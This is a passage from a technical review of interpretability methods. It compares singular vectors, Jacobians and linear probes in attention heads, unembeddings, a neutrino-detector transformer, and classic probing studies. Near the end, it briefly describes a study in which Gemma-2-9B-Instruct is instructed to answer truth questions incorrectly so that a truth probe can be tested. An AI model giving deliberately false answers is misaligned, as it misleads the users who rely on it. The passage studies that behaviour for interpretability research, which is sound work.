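Each term multiplies the query's projection onto uₖ by the key's projection onto vₖ. The left singular vectors are therefore input directions, like the right ones, whereas in a map from inputs to outputs they are output directions. A probe on query activations should be compared with the uₖ, and a probe on key activations with the vₖ.

For a given query, the gradient of the score with respect to the key is Σ σₖ(rᵀuₖ)vₖ. The score is thus sensitive to vₖ only if the query has a component along uₖ. (Golden's detached Jacobian holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves Ω out altogether.)

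### A model with visible features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested whether these singular vectors match features by building a toy model in which the feature vectors are known. A feature in this model is a vector that contributes to a token's activation when some property is present. Each activation is a sum of these vectors, each scaled by its strength. The model learns the feature vectors during training, so they can be compared directly with the singular vectors.

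The smaller version has 20 features in 10 dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. Franco and colleagues trained it on two tasks at once: recovering the strength of every feature from the activation, and making its attention head favour tokens that contain chosen features.

Without the attention head, the features settled into ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then trained a head to respond when one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, Ω had only one large singular value. The query feature aligned with the corresponding left singular vector and the key feature with the right one. The other 18 features had moved into the eight dimensions perpendicular to both vectors.

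The larger version had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and its head had to respond to 20 feature pairs. The target scores ranged from 26 for the most important pair down to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the target scores.

In the worked example, overlapping reading directions could not all match singular vectors, which are always perpendicular. The toy model avoids this problem because training also moves the features. The singular vectors tended to shift first, and the features then aligned with them. In a real model, many heads and MLPs use the same residual stream, so features may be less able to align with any one head's singular vectors.

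The alignment was reliable under ordinary settings. With four pairs and five random seeds, the average cosines were at least 0.997. It failed in some extreme cases:

- When each feature was present in only 2% of tokens, just one of the four pairs aligned. The two features of a pair rarely occurred together, so the head had little reason to learn the pair.
- When the head had four dimensions for its four pairs, two of the pairs had cosines of only 0.24. The two singular vectors may have nearly swapped places, since the comparison matched them to features by rank.
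- When there were more pairs than the head had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the smallest singular vector, so the head could not tell them apart.

In every run with several pairs, the pairs had different target scores. Equal targets could have produced equal singular values, and the SVD would then have had no unique directions to match.

### What the theorems require

Franco and colleagues also prove that alignment should occur under certain conditions. Their first three theorems hold the features fixed and train a head to respond to one pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Each token is the sum of a random subset of features, and every feature has the same chance of being included. Let Σ_X = XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the possible query features. The first theorem states that the trained Ω has rank one, with a top left singular vector proportional to

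Σ_X⁻¹x₁.

This has the same form as the probe direction in the worked example, and here the two are identical. Including x₁ in a token shifts the mean activation by x₁, and the activation covariance is proportional to Σ_X. With enough data, a least-squares probe for whether x₁ is present therefore returns Σ_X⁻¹x₁, while the difference of means returns x₁.

So the probe and the singular vector can agree exactly without pointing along the feature. If the only query features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75). This direction is perpendicular to x₂, so x₂ cannot affect the reading. It has a cosine of 1 with the probe direction but only 0.8 with x₁.

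The theorem is less surprising than it may seem, because the head is trained to imitate a target matrix that already has this form. The proof shows only that training recovers that target. The toy experiments are a stronger test because their targets depend directly on feature strengths.

The second theorem gives a condition for the singular vectors to match the features themselves. Both Σ_X and the corresponding matrix for the keys must be multiples of the identity, which means the features are spread evenly in all directions. Three unit vectors at 120° to one another in a plane meet this condition.

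The third theorem allows for small departures from even spread, but its guarantee weakens quickly. If both matrices depart by 5%, each top singular vector is within about 15° of its feature. At 10% the bound is 52°, and above about 11% there is no guarantee. Real activations are probably much less even than this, because they can have few effective dimensions. In real models, a head's singular vectors therefore seem more likely to match probes than the features themselves.

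The fourth theorem holds Ω fixed and lets the features change. If one pair already matches the top singular vectors and overlap between features carries a penalty, the second pair's key feature becomes perpendicular to the first pair's. This requires a perpendicular arrangement that does not make the attention less accurate. No theorem covers the case in the experiments, where the features and the head are trained together.

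### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If a head responds to a few features and each matches a singular vector, only a few terms in the sum for ℓ should be large. They call this sparse attention decomposition. Because attention depends on how one key's score compares with the others, they decomposed the difference between that score and the average score of the other keys.

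Franco and colleagues used prompts in which a model must identify the recipient of an action, such as predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They studied 12 attention heads of Pythia-160M that earlier research had identified as involved in this task. On one such prompt, the decomposition in these heads became much sparser on average during training. The sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, so it depends on the particular directions and not merely on the matrix having a few large singular values.

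The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because each term also depends on how far the two activations extend along the singular vectors. Examining only the top few singular vectors of these heads would therefore miss the ones that mattered most on this prompt.

Franco and colleagues also count the terms needed to reach the total. The count was typically one to four in Pythia and small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2. This count can make a decomposition look sparser than it is. If the terms are 10, −9, 8 and −8, the total is 1, so the first term alone exceeds it even though all four are large. Their plots for Pythia do contain large terms of both signs. The sparsity measure in the rotation test avoids this problem by using absolute values.

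Sparsity is expected if singular vectors align with features, but it does not prove that they do. Activations in language models often share a few dominant directions, and some singular vectors may align with these instead of with any specific feature, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a singular vector matches a feature, the decomposition does not show what the feature represents.

### Interventions in GPT-2

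Experiments that change a model along its singular directions provide more direct evidence that the model uses them. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). For each task, they learned a set of weights, or mask, that kept as few singular directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. For most of the matrices, they replaced the activations along the discarded directions with those from a similar prompt with a different answer.

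When the task was to identify the recipient, about 9% of the directions were enough to reproduce the model's prediction 77% of the time, though accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task that requires a pronoun to match a name, about 3% of the directions reproduced 86% of the predictions. The learned selections preserved the predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values did, so the highest-gain directions were again not the most important ones.

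Ahmad and colleagues found two directions that show why. Both are in the matrices through which attention heads write to the residual stream, and both raise the scores of words such as "her" and "she". Their average inputs on prompts that call for each pronoun were as follows.

| Direction | Gain | Mean input, "he" prompts | Mean input, "she" prompts | Gain × difference | Mask weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
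| Layer 11, head 7 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |

The first direction has more than twice the gain of the second and an equally clear label, but its input hardly differs between the two kinds of prompt. The learned mask almost entirely removes this direction, even though decoding it into words would suggest that it controls the choice of pronoun.

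Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the inputs to the gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender. When they also multiplied the directions' gains, by 20 in one experiment, nearly every predicted pronoun flipped. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them, because a twentyfold gain is far outside the model's normal operation.

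Ahmad and colleagues also assign roles to singular vectors within a single head. In head 6 of layer 9, one vector gives names high values and action words low values. Another responds strongly to the first token of any prompt. These descriptions come from inspecting activations, and Ahmad and colleagues say the claim that the directions correspond to interpretable, causally relevant subroutines lacks formal justification.

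### Concept directions at the output

The right singular vectors of the unembedding matrix W are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which is proportional to the second-moment matrix of W's rows. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, compute the second-moment matrix from the tokens of one language and examine where concept directions lie among its eigenvectors. They use 17 models and 27 concepts, including verb tense, male versus female, and the relation between countries and capitals.

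The vector for each concept is a difference of means, the average difference between final-layer activations over pairs of words that differ in that concept, such as a verb and its past tense. The model receives each word without a surrounding sentence, so the results may not hold for concepts that depend on context.

They then go through the eigenvectors from strongest to weakest, keeping running totals of the share of the concept direction's squared length and the share of the sum of the eigenvalues. Plotting the first total against the second gives a curve, and the Gini deviation is the signed area between that curve and a diagonal line. It is negative if the concept direction lies mostly along the weaker eigenvectors.

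The average Gini deviation over the 17 models was −0.282, and it was negative in every model. But random directions also tend to give negative values. Suppose two eigenvectors have 90% and 10% of the total eigenvalue. A random direction has on average half its squared length on each, so its curve passes through (0.9, 0.5), below the diagonal, and the Gini deviation is −0.2. The random baseline that Acharya and colleagues report for nine Qwen models ranges from −0.161 to −0.207.

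A second measure, the spectral centre of mass, has a random baseline for all 17 models. It is the fraction of the total eigenvalue, counted from the largest down, needed to cover half of a direction's squared length. It averaged 0.926 for concept directions and 0.758 for random ones. The gap was between 0.078 and 0.286 in 14 models, but close to zero in Llama-3.2-3B (+0.001) and Llama-3.2-1B (−0.010), and negative in OLMoE-1B-7B (−0.116). Concept directions therefore tend towards the weak end of the spectrum in most of the models, but not all.

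Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever they share, which could remove components along strong directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore also trained logistic regression probes, whose directions do not come from subtracting pairs.

| Model | Gini: difference of means | Gini: probe | Gini: random | Centre-of-mass gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.272 | −0.185 | −0.175 | +0.238 |
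| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | −0.167 | – | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.364 | failed | – | +0.078 |

(The centre-of-mass gap is for the difference of means.)

The probes are weak evidence, though Acharya and colleagues take them as confirmation. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes differ from random directions by only 0.010. Llama-3.2-3B has no random Gini baseline, but in the Qwen models that baseline closely follows the random centre of mass. If the same relation holds in Llama, its baseline is about −0.20, and both of its concept scores are less negative than chance. On Gemma-2-9B, the probes had only 50% accuracy for 25 of the 27 concepts, so Acharya and colleagues excluded them. They attribute the failure to the scale of Gemma's activations, which they had not centred.

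SAE features from three models scored between −0.193 and −0.276, which partly overlaps with the random baselines for Qwen. So only the difference of means has clear evidence of a shift towards the weak end across many models. It estimates a writing direction, whereas a probe estimates a reading direction, so the two need not behave alike.

Another of their experiments suggests that a direction's gain at the output is only weakly related to what a probe can decode from it. They trained probes for parts of speech on activations restricted to the strongest or weakest tenth of the eigenvectors. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 55.4% for the strongest tenth, 50.6% for the weakest and 52.6% for random subspaces of the same size. The strongest tenth did better than the weakest in six of eight models, by at most 5.2 percentage points, and the weakest did slightly better in the other two.

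### The opposite pattern in the unembedding rows

Acharya and colleagues also built concept directions from the unembedding matrix by averaging the differences between the rows for paired words. These directions had positive Gini deviations in all four models tested, from +0.046 to +0.103, whereas differences between random pairs of tokens scored between −0.071 and −0.124. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model rotates concepts from strong directions in its vocabulary to weak ones in its activations.

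There may be a simpler explanation. The row for "queen" determines when the model predicts "queen" as the next token, whereas the model uses the final activation at the word "queen" to predict the token after it. So a direction that separates "king" from "queen" as possible next tokens doesn't necessarily separate the activations at those two words.

The algebra also allows the two kinds of direction to differ. Let t be a pattern of changes in token scores, such as +1 for "queen" and −1 for "king". Then Wᵀt is the corresponding row contrast, and W†t is the smallest step that comes as close as possible to producing t and nothing else. Wᵀt favours strong directions and W†t favours weak ones, as with the transposed Jacobian of DaP and the inverted Jacobian of LRCs. If training rewards activations that change a few scores without disturbing the rest, writing directions could end up closer to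 the weak directions, but whether this explains the results is untested.

### Small gains that change the prediction

In three of the five models that Acharya and colleagues steered, a concept vector's component along the weakest tenth of the eigenvectors disrupted ordinary text less than its component along the strongest tenth. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not show this difference, so the results don't establish that concept directions at the weak end generally have little effect on the output.

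However, Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found that weak directions can matter a great deal. Xu took the weakest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, and replaced each final activation's component along them with its average value. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but its average effects on the predicted probabilities and on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token, were several times as large.

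A singular value of the output weights counts every token equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible ones. Suppose 10,000 implausible tokens have weights of 1 or −1 on axis 1, "cup" and "glass" have weights of 1 and −1 on axis 2, and all other weights are zero. The singular values are √10,000 = 100 for axis 1 and √2 ≈ 1.4 for axis 2. After "She poured the milk into the", a small step along axis 1 has almost no effect on the prediction, but a one-unit step along axis 2 shifts the log-odds between "cup" and "glass" by 2.

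Xu confirmed that the two most probable tokens differ along the weakest directions. By chance, these directions would contain 5% of the squared difference between the two tokens' rows, but they contained several times that much. This doesn't contradict the row contrasts of Acharya and colleagues, which average over word pairs chosen for a concept, not over likely alternatives in a given context.

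The weakest directions changed the predicted probabilities more than random ones did in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a minority of documents account for most of the average increase in loss. Across most of the spectrum, the change in prediction for a given movement of the scores was within about a factor of two of the value for random directions. The gain is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a direction affects predictions, except for the weakest directions.

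In terms of the SVD, the problem is the choice of output. If the output is the list of token scores, the right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of WᵀW. For small changes, Xu's measure of the change in prediction replaces this matrix with

Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with these on its diagonal. Pairs of tokens now count in proportion to the product of their probabilities. Because p depends on the prompt, the sensitive directions do too, even though W is fixed.

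### Why both results can hold

An attention head's query-key matrix has few dimensions (64 in GPT-2 Small), and a head that responds to only a few features can have a separate singular vector for each. The unembedding matrix scores 32,000 to 256,000 tokens in the models that Acharya and colleagues studied but has only a few thousand dimensions, so its rows cannot all be orthogonal. Its top singular directions are those along which the whole vocabulary varies most, while a concept such as grammatical gender distinguishes only a small part of it.

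The two papers also measure different things. Franco and colleagues test whether a feature matches an individual singular vector, while Acharya and colleagues test whether concept directions lie among the strong or weak singular vectors. A concept direction among the weak singular vectors could match one of them exactly or be spread over hundreds, and the Gini deviation would not distinguish the two cases.

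To test the match directly in a real model, a researcher could train a probe to detect whether a name has already appeared in the prompt, using the activations that enter a head known to depend on repeated names. If Franco and colleagues are right, the probe direction should lie close to one of that head's singular vectors, or to the span of a few of them, and much farther from those of heads with other functions. The researcher should compare the probe direction with all of the head's singular vectors, not just the strongest, and correct the highest cosine similarity for the number of vectors compared.

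## A neutrino detector model: the axis it uses and the quantities probes find

In a language model, information can reach the output by many routes, so a direction that seems unused in one place may matter in another. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied a physics model in which all the information used for the prediction passes through one vector of 256 numbers. They found almost no alignment between linear probes on that vector and the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

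The model analyses data from IceCube, an observatory with 5,160 light sensors spread through a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. A neutrino that interacts in the ice produces light, and physicists use the pattern of light pulses to work out where the neutrino came from. Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy (2024) trained PolarBERT, a transformer, for this task in two stages. *CURTAIN* (2026), a paper on a newer model of the same kind, describes the first stage, which needs no labels. The model learns to predict which sensors recorded a hidden quarter of the pulses, and also the event's total charge, a measure of how much light the sensors recorded. The second stage is fine-tuning on simulated events, whose directions are known.

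PolarBERT's eight transformer blocks build up a summary vector for each event, and a small network called the direction head predicts a direction from the final summary vector alone. Its predictions are rough, with an average error of 59.0°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

### One axis for the whole dataset

The head's output has three coordinates, so its Jacobian J for one event has three rows and 256 columns. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues standardised the summary vectors, computed J for 8,000 events, averaged JᵀJ and took the top eigenvector as the axis to which the head is most sensitive. They used the same standardised units for the probes.

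The resulting axis was stable. A separate set of events gave an axis only 5.6° away, and the first axis accounted for 98% of the total squared gain in the second set. But for individual events, the axis accounted for a median of 0% of the squared gain and a mean of 14.9%.

These figures are compatible because the total gives more weight to events with large gains. If v is the axis and ‖Jᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared gains for event i, the axis's share of the total is

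Σ‖Jᵢv‖² / Σ‖Jᵢ‖²,

which is an average of the events' own shares, weighted by ‖Jᵢ‖². Suppose that 15% of events had all their sensitivity along the axis and the others had none there. For the total to reach 98%, the typical gain in the first group would have to be about 17 times that in the second. So the axis mostly describes a minority of very sensitive events, which is the weakness of averaging JᵀJ that appeared in the worked example.

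One possible cause is the way the head produces a direction. If it computes a raw vector and divides it by its length, the same small change rotates a short vector much more than a long one. A few events with short vectors could then dominate the average. Dividing each J by its overall size before averaging would give every event equal weight and show whether the typical event has a different axis.

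In the abstract of a talk, *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini (2026) describe the head as relying on "a single axis with no simple physical meaning". This is too strong, because the paper itself treats the axis as a summary of where sensitivity concentrates across the dataset, not as something every prediction passes through.

### Alignment with the probes

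Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared the axis with linear probes for total charge, the share of "auxiliary" pulses (which are more likely to be noise), the neutrino's zenith (its angle from the vertical), and the direction head's error. The charge probe had the highest absolute cosine with the axis, but it was at most 0.1, even though a probe accounts for 96% of the variation in charge across events.

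A cosine of 0.1 is about what chance would produce, since the best of four independent random directions in 256 dimensions would reach it more than a third of the time.

The axis is much closer to the directions along which the summary vectors vary most. Its cosines with the first two principal components are 0.62 and 0.52, so about 65% of its squared length lies in their plane, compared with 0.8% for a random direction. Real activations therefore probably vary a good deal along the axis, which matters for whether the head uses it.

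But it also makes the low cosines with the probes harder to interpret. Even a small weight on a direction with a large spread can account for much of the variance in a probe's score. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the axis and a variance of 1 along every perpendicular direction, with no correlation between them. If a probe has a cosine of 0.1 with the axis, about half the variance of its score comes from the axis, and the score has a correlation of 0.71 with the activation's component along it. The axis would then carry a lot of information about charge despite the low cosine.

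Some evidence suggests that this does not happen here. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues looked for a principal component that tracks event quality and brightness, and selected the tenth, which is perpendicular to the two that make up most of the axis. Correlating each event's component along the axis with its charge, zenith and other properties would test this more directly than a cosine can.

The neutrino's direction is the most obvious quantity to compare with the axis. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a linear probe for all three coordinates of the direction to choose which layer to study. Its average error was 61.0°, almost as good as the direction head's 59.0°, so most of the directional information that the head extracts is also available to a linear probe. For direction, however, they compared the axis only with the zenith probe. The three weight vectors of the full direction probe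 span a subspace that would contain about 1.2% of a random axis's squared length. If it contained a much larger share of the actual axis's squared length, that would suggest that the "unnamed" axis carries ordinary directional information.

A low overlap with that subspace could have more than one explanation. The axis may reflect effects that change sign between events, which a linear probe would miss. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that pushing along their sensitive directions changed the prediction differently from event to event, and not by a fixed rotation. So the axis may affect the prediction in a way that depends on the rest of the summary, and a probe for a single quantity might not find it.

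### Removing the named features

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used SAE features instead of the probe directions for their interventions. Most of the 1,024 features in their main SAE matched no physical concept they tested. The clearest exception was a "bright-clean" feature, which is active when an event has a high total charge and few auxiliary pulses. Its activation was higher for a random bright, clean event than for a random dim, noisy one 91% of the time, and it remained informative when they compared events with similar pulse counts, charges and directions. Every validated feature, including this one, had a cosine of no more than 0.15 with the axis.

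Removing this feature changed the direction head's average error by less than 0.1°, about the same as removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Removing all 194 features that became weaker as the share of auxiliary pulses rose had no measurable effect, nor did removing 135 that became stronger. Copying the features' values from clean events into noisy ones, or the reverse, made no more difference than the controls did. These results mostly held across four separately trained SAEs. In one, removing the family of clean features changed the output by about 10°, but that family included a feature needed to reconstruct the summary vector.

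For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average moved the predicted direction by 56.4°. That figure measures how far the prediction moves, while the results for individual features measure changes in its error. When a prediction is already 59° off, moving it 5° in a random direction raises the expected error by only about 0.07°. The effect on error would be much easier to see in events with small errors, but the average movement of the predictions would better test whether the head depends on a feature at all.

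Removing one feature did increase the error substantially, by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim clean ones. Raising the feature above its natural value also made the predictions worse. Its average value rises with charge, but it barely distinguishes individual bright events from dim ones. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues interpret it as a support for the representation, not as a brightness signal. This seems right, since a head that responded to brightness should not depend on this feature staying near its usual value in both bright and dim events.

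An ordinary SAE might have missed the features that the direction head uses, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four more SAEs to preserve the head's output. Two of them also had a penalty for reconstructing the summary badly. Each of the four contained between 6 and 16 features whose removal changed the prediction, and none of these features matched a physical concept. The two with the reconstruction penalty also contained a bright-clean feature, but removing it had no effect on the direction head.

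In one SAE with that penalty, the features that affected the prediction had a cosine of about 0.8 with the head's most sensitive directions. A random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the span of six others. The two label-free methods agree with each other much better than either agrees with the named quantities. Some of this agreement is expected because both methods start from the head's output, but it still makes it less likely that the axis is an artefact of how the Jacobians were averaged.

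Moving the summary along the Jacobian's sensitive directions changed the predicted direction, but this is a weak test because those directions were chosen for their gain. Swapping values along the axis between real events would show how much the head normally relies on it.

### A head that does use the named features

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same summary vectors, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This error head predicts how far off the direction head will be. Removing the bright-clean feature had a clear effect on this head, multiplying one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36, so a predicted error of 10° would rise to 14°. Removing the feature raised the predicted error with all four SAEs, and removing the whole family of clean features raised it further.

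| | Direction head | Error head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top axis's share of total squared gain | 98% | 78% |
| Angle between axes from two sets of events | 5.6° | 0.4° |
| Median share of one event's squared gain | 0% | 77% |
| Probe closest to the axis | charge | angular error |
| Effect of removing the bright-clean feature | error changes by under 0.1° | predicted error rises from 10° to 14° |

The error head's axis describes most individual events well, and it aligns most closely with the probe for angular error, followed by the probes for event quality. The match with the error probe is almost guaranteed, because the head and the probe are both fitted to angular error using the same vector. A linear version of the head performed about as well as the nonlinear one. If the head is nearly linear, its gradient is similar for every event and should point roughly along the probe direction. The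 SVD and the probe agree here because a person chose the labelled concept as the head's output.

The result for event quality is more informative because the head was not explicitly trained to use it. Event quality is a sensible cue, since the direction of a bright, clean event should be easier to work out. Auxiliary activity is also a plausible cue, but removing its feature lowered the predicted error only slightly, and in most of the SAEs the change was too small to count as an effect. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues suggest that the clean features may already provide the same information.

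### Use depends on what reads the vector

The bright-clean feature and the vector that contains it are the same in both experiments; only the head differs. Whether a direction is used therefore depends on both the vector and the head applied to it, so the claim that "the model doesn't use this information" is incomplete unless it specifies the output.

PolarBERT's first stage of training also helps explain why charge can be so easy to decode when the direction head hardly depends on brightness. The model had to predict total charge in that stage, so its summary vector had to contain that information. A linear probe accounted for 99.7% of the variation in charge before fine-tuning and 96.0% afterwards. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly erodes directions that the new task doesn't need. A probe may therefore find information left over from an earlier training objective.

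Information that one head doesn't use can still be valuable. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues kept only the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the direction head's median error fell from 51.3° to about 3.2°. Keeping the 20% with the highest charge reduced it only to 20.2°.

Testing whether the model uses a quantity is unusually easy at the final summary vector. It is harder in the second of the model's eight blocks, where an SAE feature of the summary tracks how deep in the detector an event took place and separates deep from shallow events almost perfectly. Removing this feature changed the direction head's error by less than 0.01°, but that doesn't show that the prediction is independent of depth. At that stage the vectors for individual pulses also contain position information, which later blocks can still add to the summary.

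*PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2025) reports that a typical PolarBERT model has only 7.6 million parameters, and the results in this section don't show how often probes and sensitive directions would disagree in a large language model. However, it should matter more there which component reads the activation, because many attention heads and MLPs read each activation in the residual stream, and each has its own Jacobian. A probe direction could have almost no gain in one of them and a large gain in another, and the Jacobian of the whole remaining network would show only their combined effect on the chosen output.

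## A truth probe: what it reads and what the model uses

The neutrino model's direction head hardly depends on an event's brightness, although a probe can decode total charge from the head's input almost perfectly. Language-model researchers have worried about such cases since at least 2019. They first tested whether a probe had merely memorised its labels, and later removed the decoded information to see whether the model needed it. A 2026 study of a truth probe compares the probe with the gradient of the model's answer.

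### Control tasks

High accuracy may reflect what a probe learned from its labels rather than what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

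A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may come from a greater capacity to memorise. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers, because linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first but more selective on the second.

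Later papers found problems with the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this can make the task trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that had looked highly selective on other tests, and it scored 74.5% on random labels. The paper therefore questions whether only the probe can be responsible for such success. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. This measure depends on how easy the labels are to extract as well as on the probe's final accuracy.

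Researchers still use adapted control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could succeed by detecting how far along the chain an activation came from.

A selective probe can still decode something the model ignores. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, attributes this problem to training the probe separately from the model and without involving the model's original task. It describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of a linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

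Belinkov also describes a contrary result. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used the probe's gradient to adjust a language model's activations. The model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement, so this probe had found something the model used. Belinkov therefore recommends interventions to test whether a model uses a property.

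### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They measured its use of a property by removing that property from its activations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained linear classifiers to detect the property, projected out the directions those classifiers relied on, and trained new classifiers on what remained. They repeated this until a classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

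BERT's normal accuracy at the final layer was 94% when the word it had to predict was visible in the input. Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut this to 12%, while removing random directions cut it to 56%. But removing information about where phrases start and end slightly raised accuracy, even though probes had identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy and phrase ends with 83%, compared with about 59% for guessing. This is good evidence that decodable information can be unused, at least after the final layer. BERT may have used the information earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. It may also make slight use of phrase ends when the word is hidden, since removing them then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions.

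Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much accuracy the model loses when the probe's property is removed, but this finding is much weaker. Raw accuracy is hard to compare across properties because some are easier to guess. For example, a probe for named entities scored 94%, but guessing would have scored 86%. Ranking probes by their improvement over guessing instead gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the model's lost accuracy. With only six properties, neither correlation is reliable.

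INLP can also remove far too much. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations to eliminate grammatical dependencies. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared INLP with mean projection, which removes one difference of means per class. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal.

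| Removed | Dependencies | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP directions | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean-projection directions | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the INLP directions, so the INLP results do not show that BERT uses those properties. The mean-projection results show that BERT does use them, but the effects are much smaller than the original ones. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave broadly similar results.

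Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. Excessive removal would make an unused property look used, but this is less of a concern for phrase boundaries because removing them did no damage.

### Complete and selective removal

Another problem with amnesic probing is that it uses a probe to determine what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on unrelated features even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy.

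Suppose axis 1 carries the concept and axis 2 carries something else that the model's task depends on. Examples with the concept lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and examples without it lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Axis 1 alone separates the two groups, with a distance of 1 between the boundary and the nearest examples. A support vector machine maximises this distance, so it returns the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which increases the distance to 1.41.

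Projecting out the diagonal maps (1, 1) to (0, 0). A model that depends only on axis 2 loses its information about that example, and its performance drops. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the model used the concept, even though the model never used it.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) sets out two requirements for interventions. They should be complete, which for a removal means that no information about the target property remains, and selective, which means that other properties stay unchanged. ("Selective" means something different in control tasks.) An incomplete removal can hide the fact that the model uses a property, and an unselective one can make the model appear to use a property that it doesn't.

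Researchers tested interventions on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, using separately trained probes to score completeness and selectivity from 0 to 1. In the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, a related method, uses the same classifiers but moves activations to the other side of the classifiers' boundary, for example from singular to plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. No method was reliable in every layer.

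The low completeness score for INLP may be partly an artefact. The scoring probes were trained on activations of singular and plural subjects, so an activation with number deleted is unlike anything in their training data. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is a good reason to prefer changing a property's value to deleting it.

### A truth probe and the gradient

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, on topics such as cities and chemical symbols, and instructed it to answer incorrectly when asked whether they were true. They summarised its answer as one number,

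M = score of "True" − score of "False".

M is a single number, so the local linear map has one row, the gradient g of M. Its only right singular vector with non-zero gain is g/‖g‖. Comparing the probe with the SVD therefore means comparing it with the gradient.

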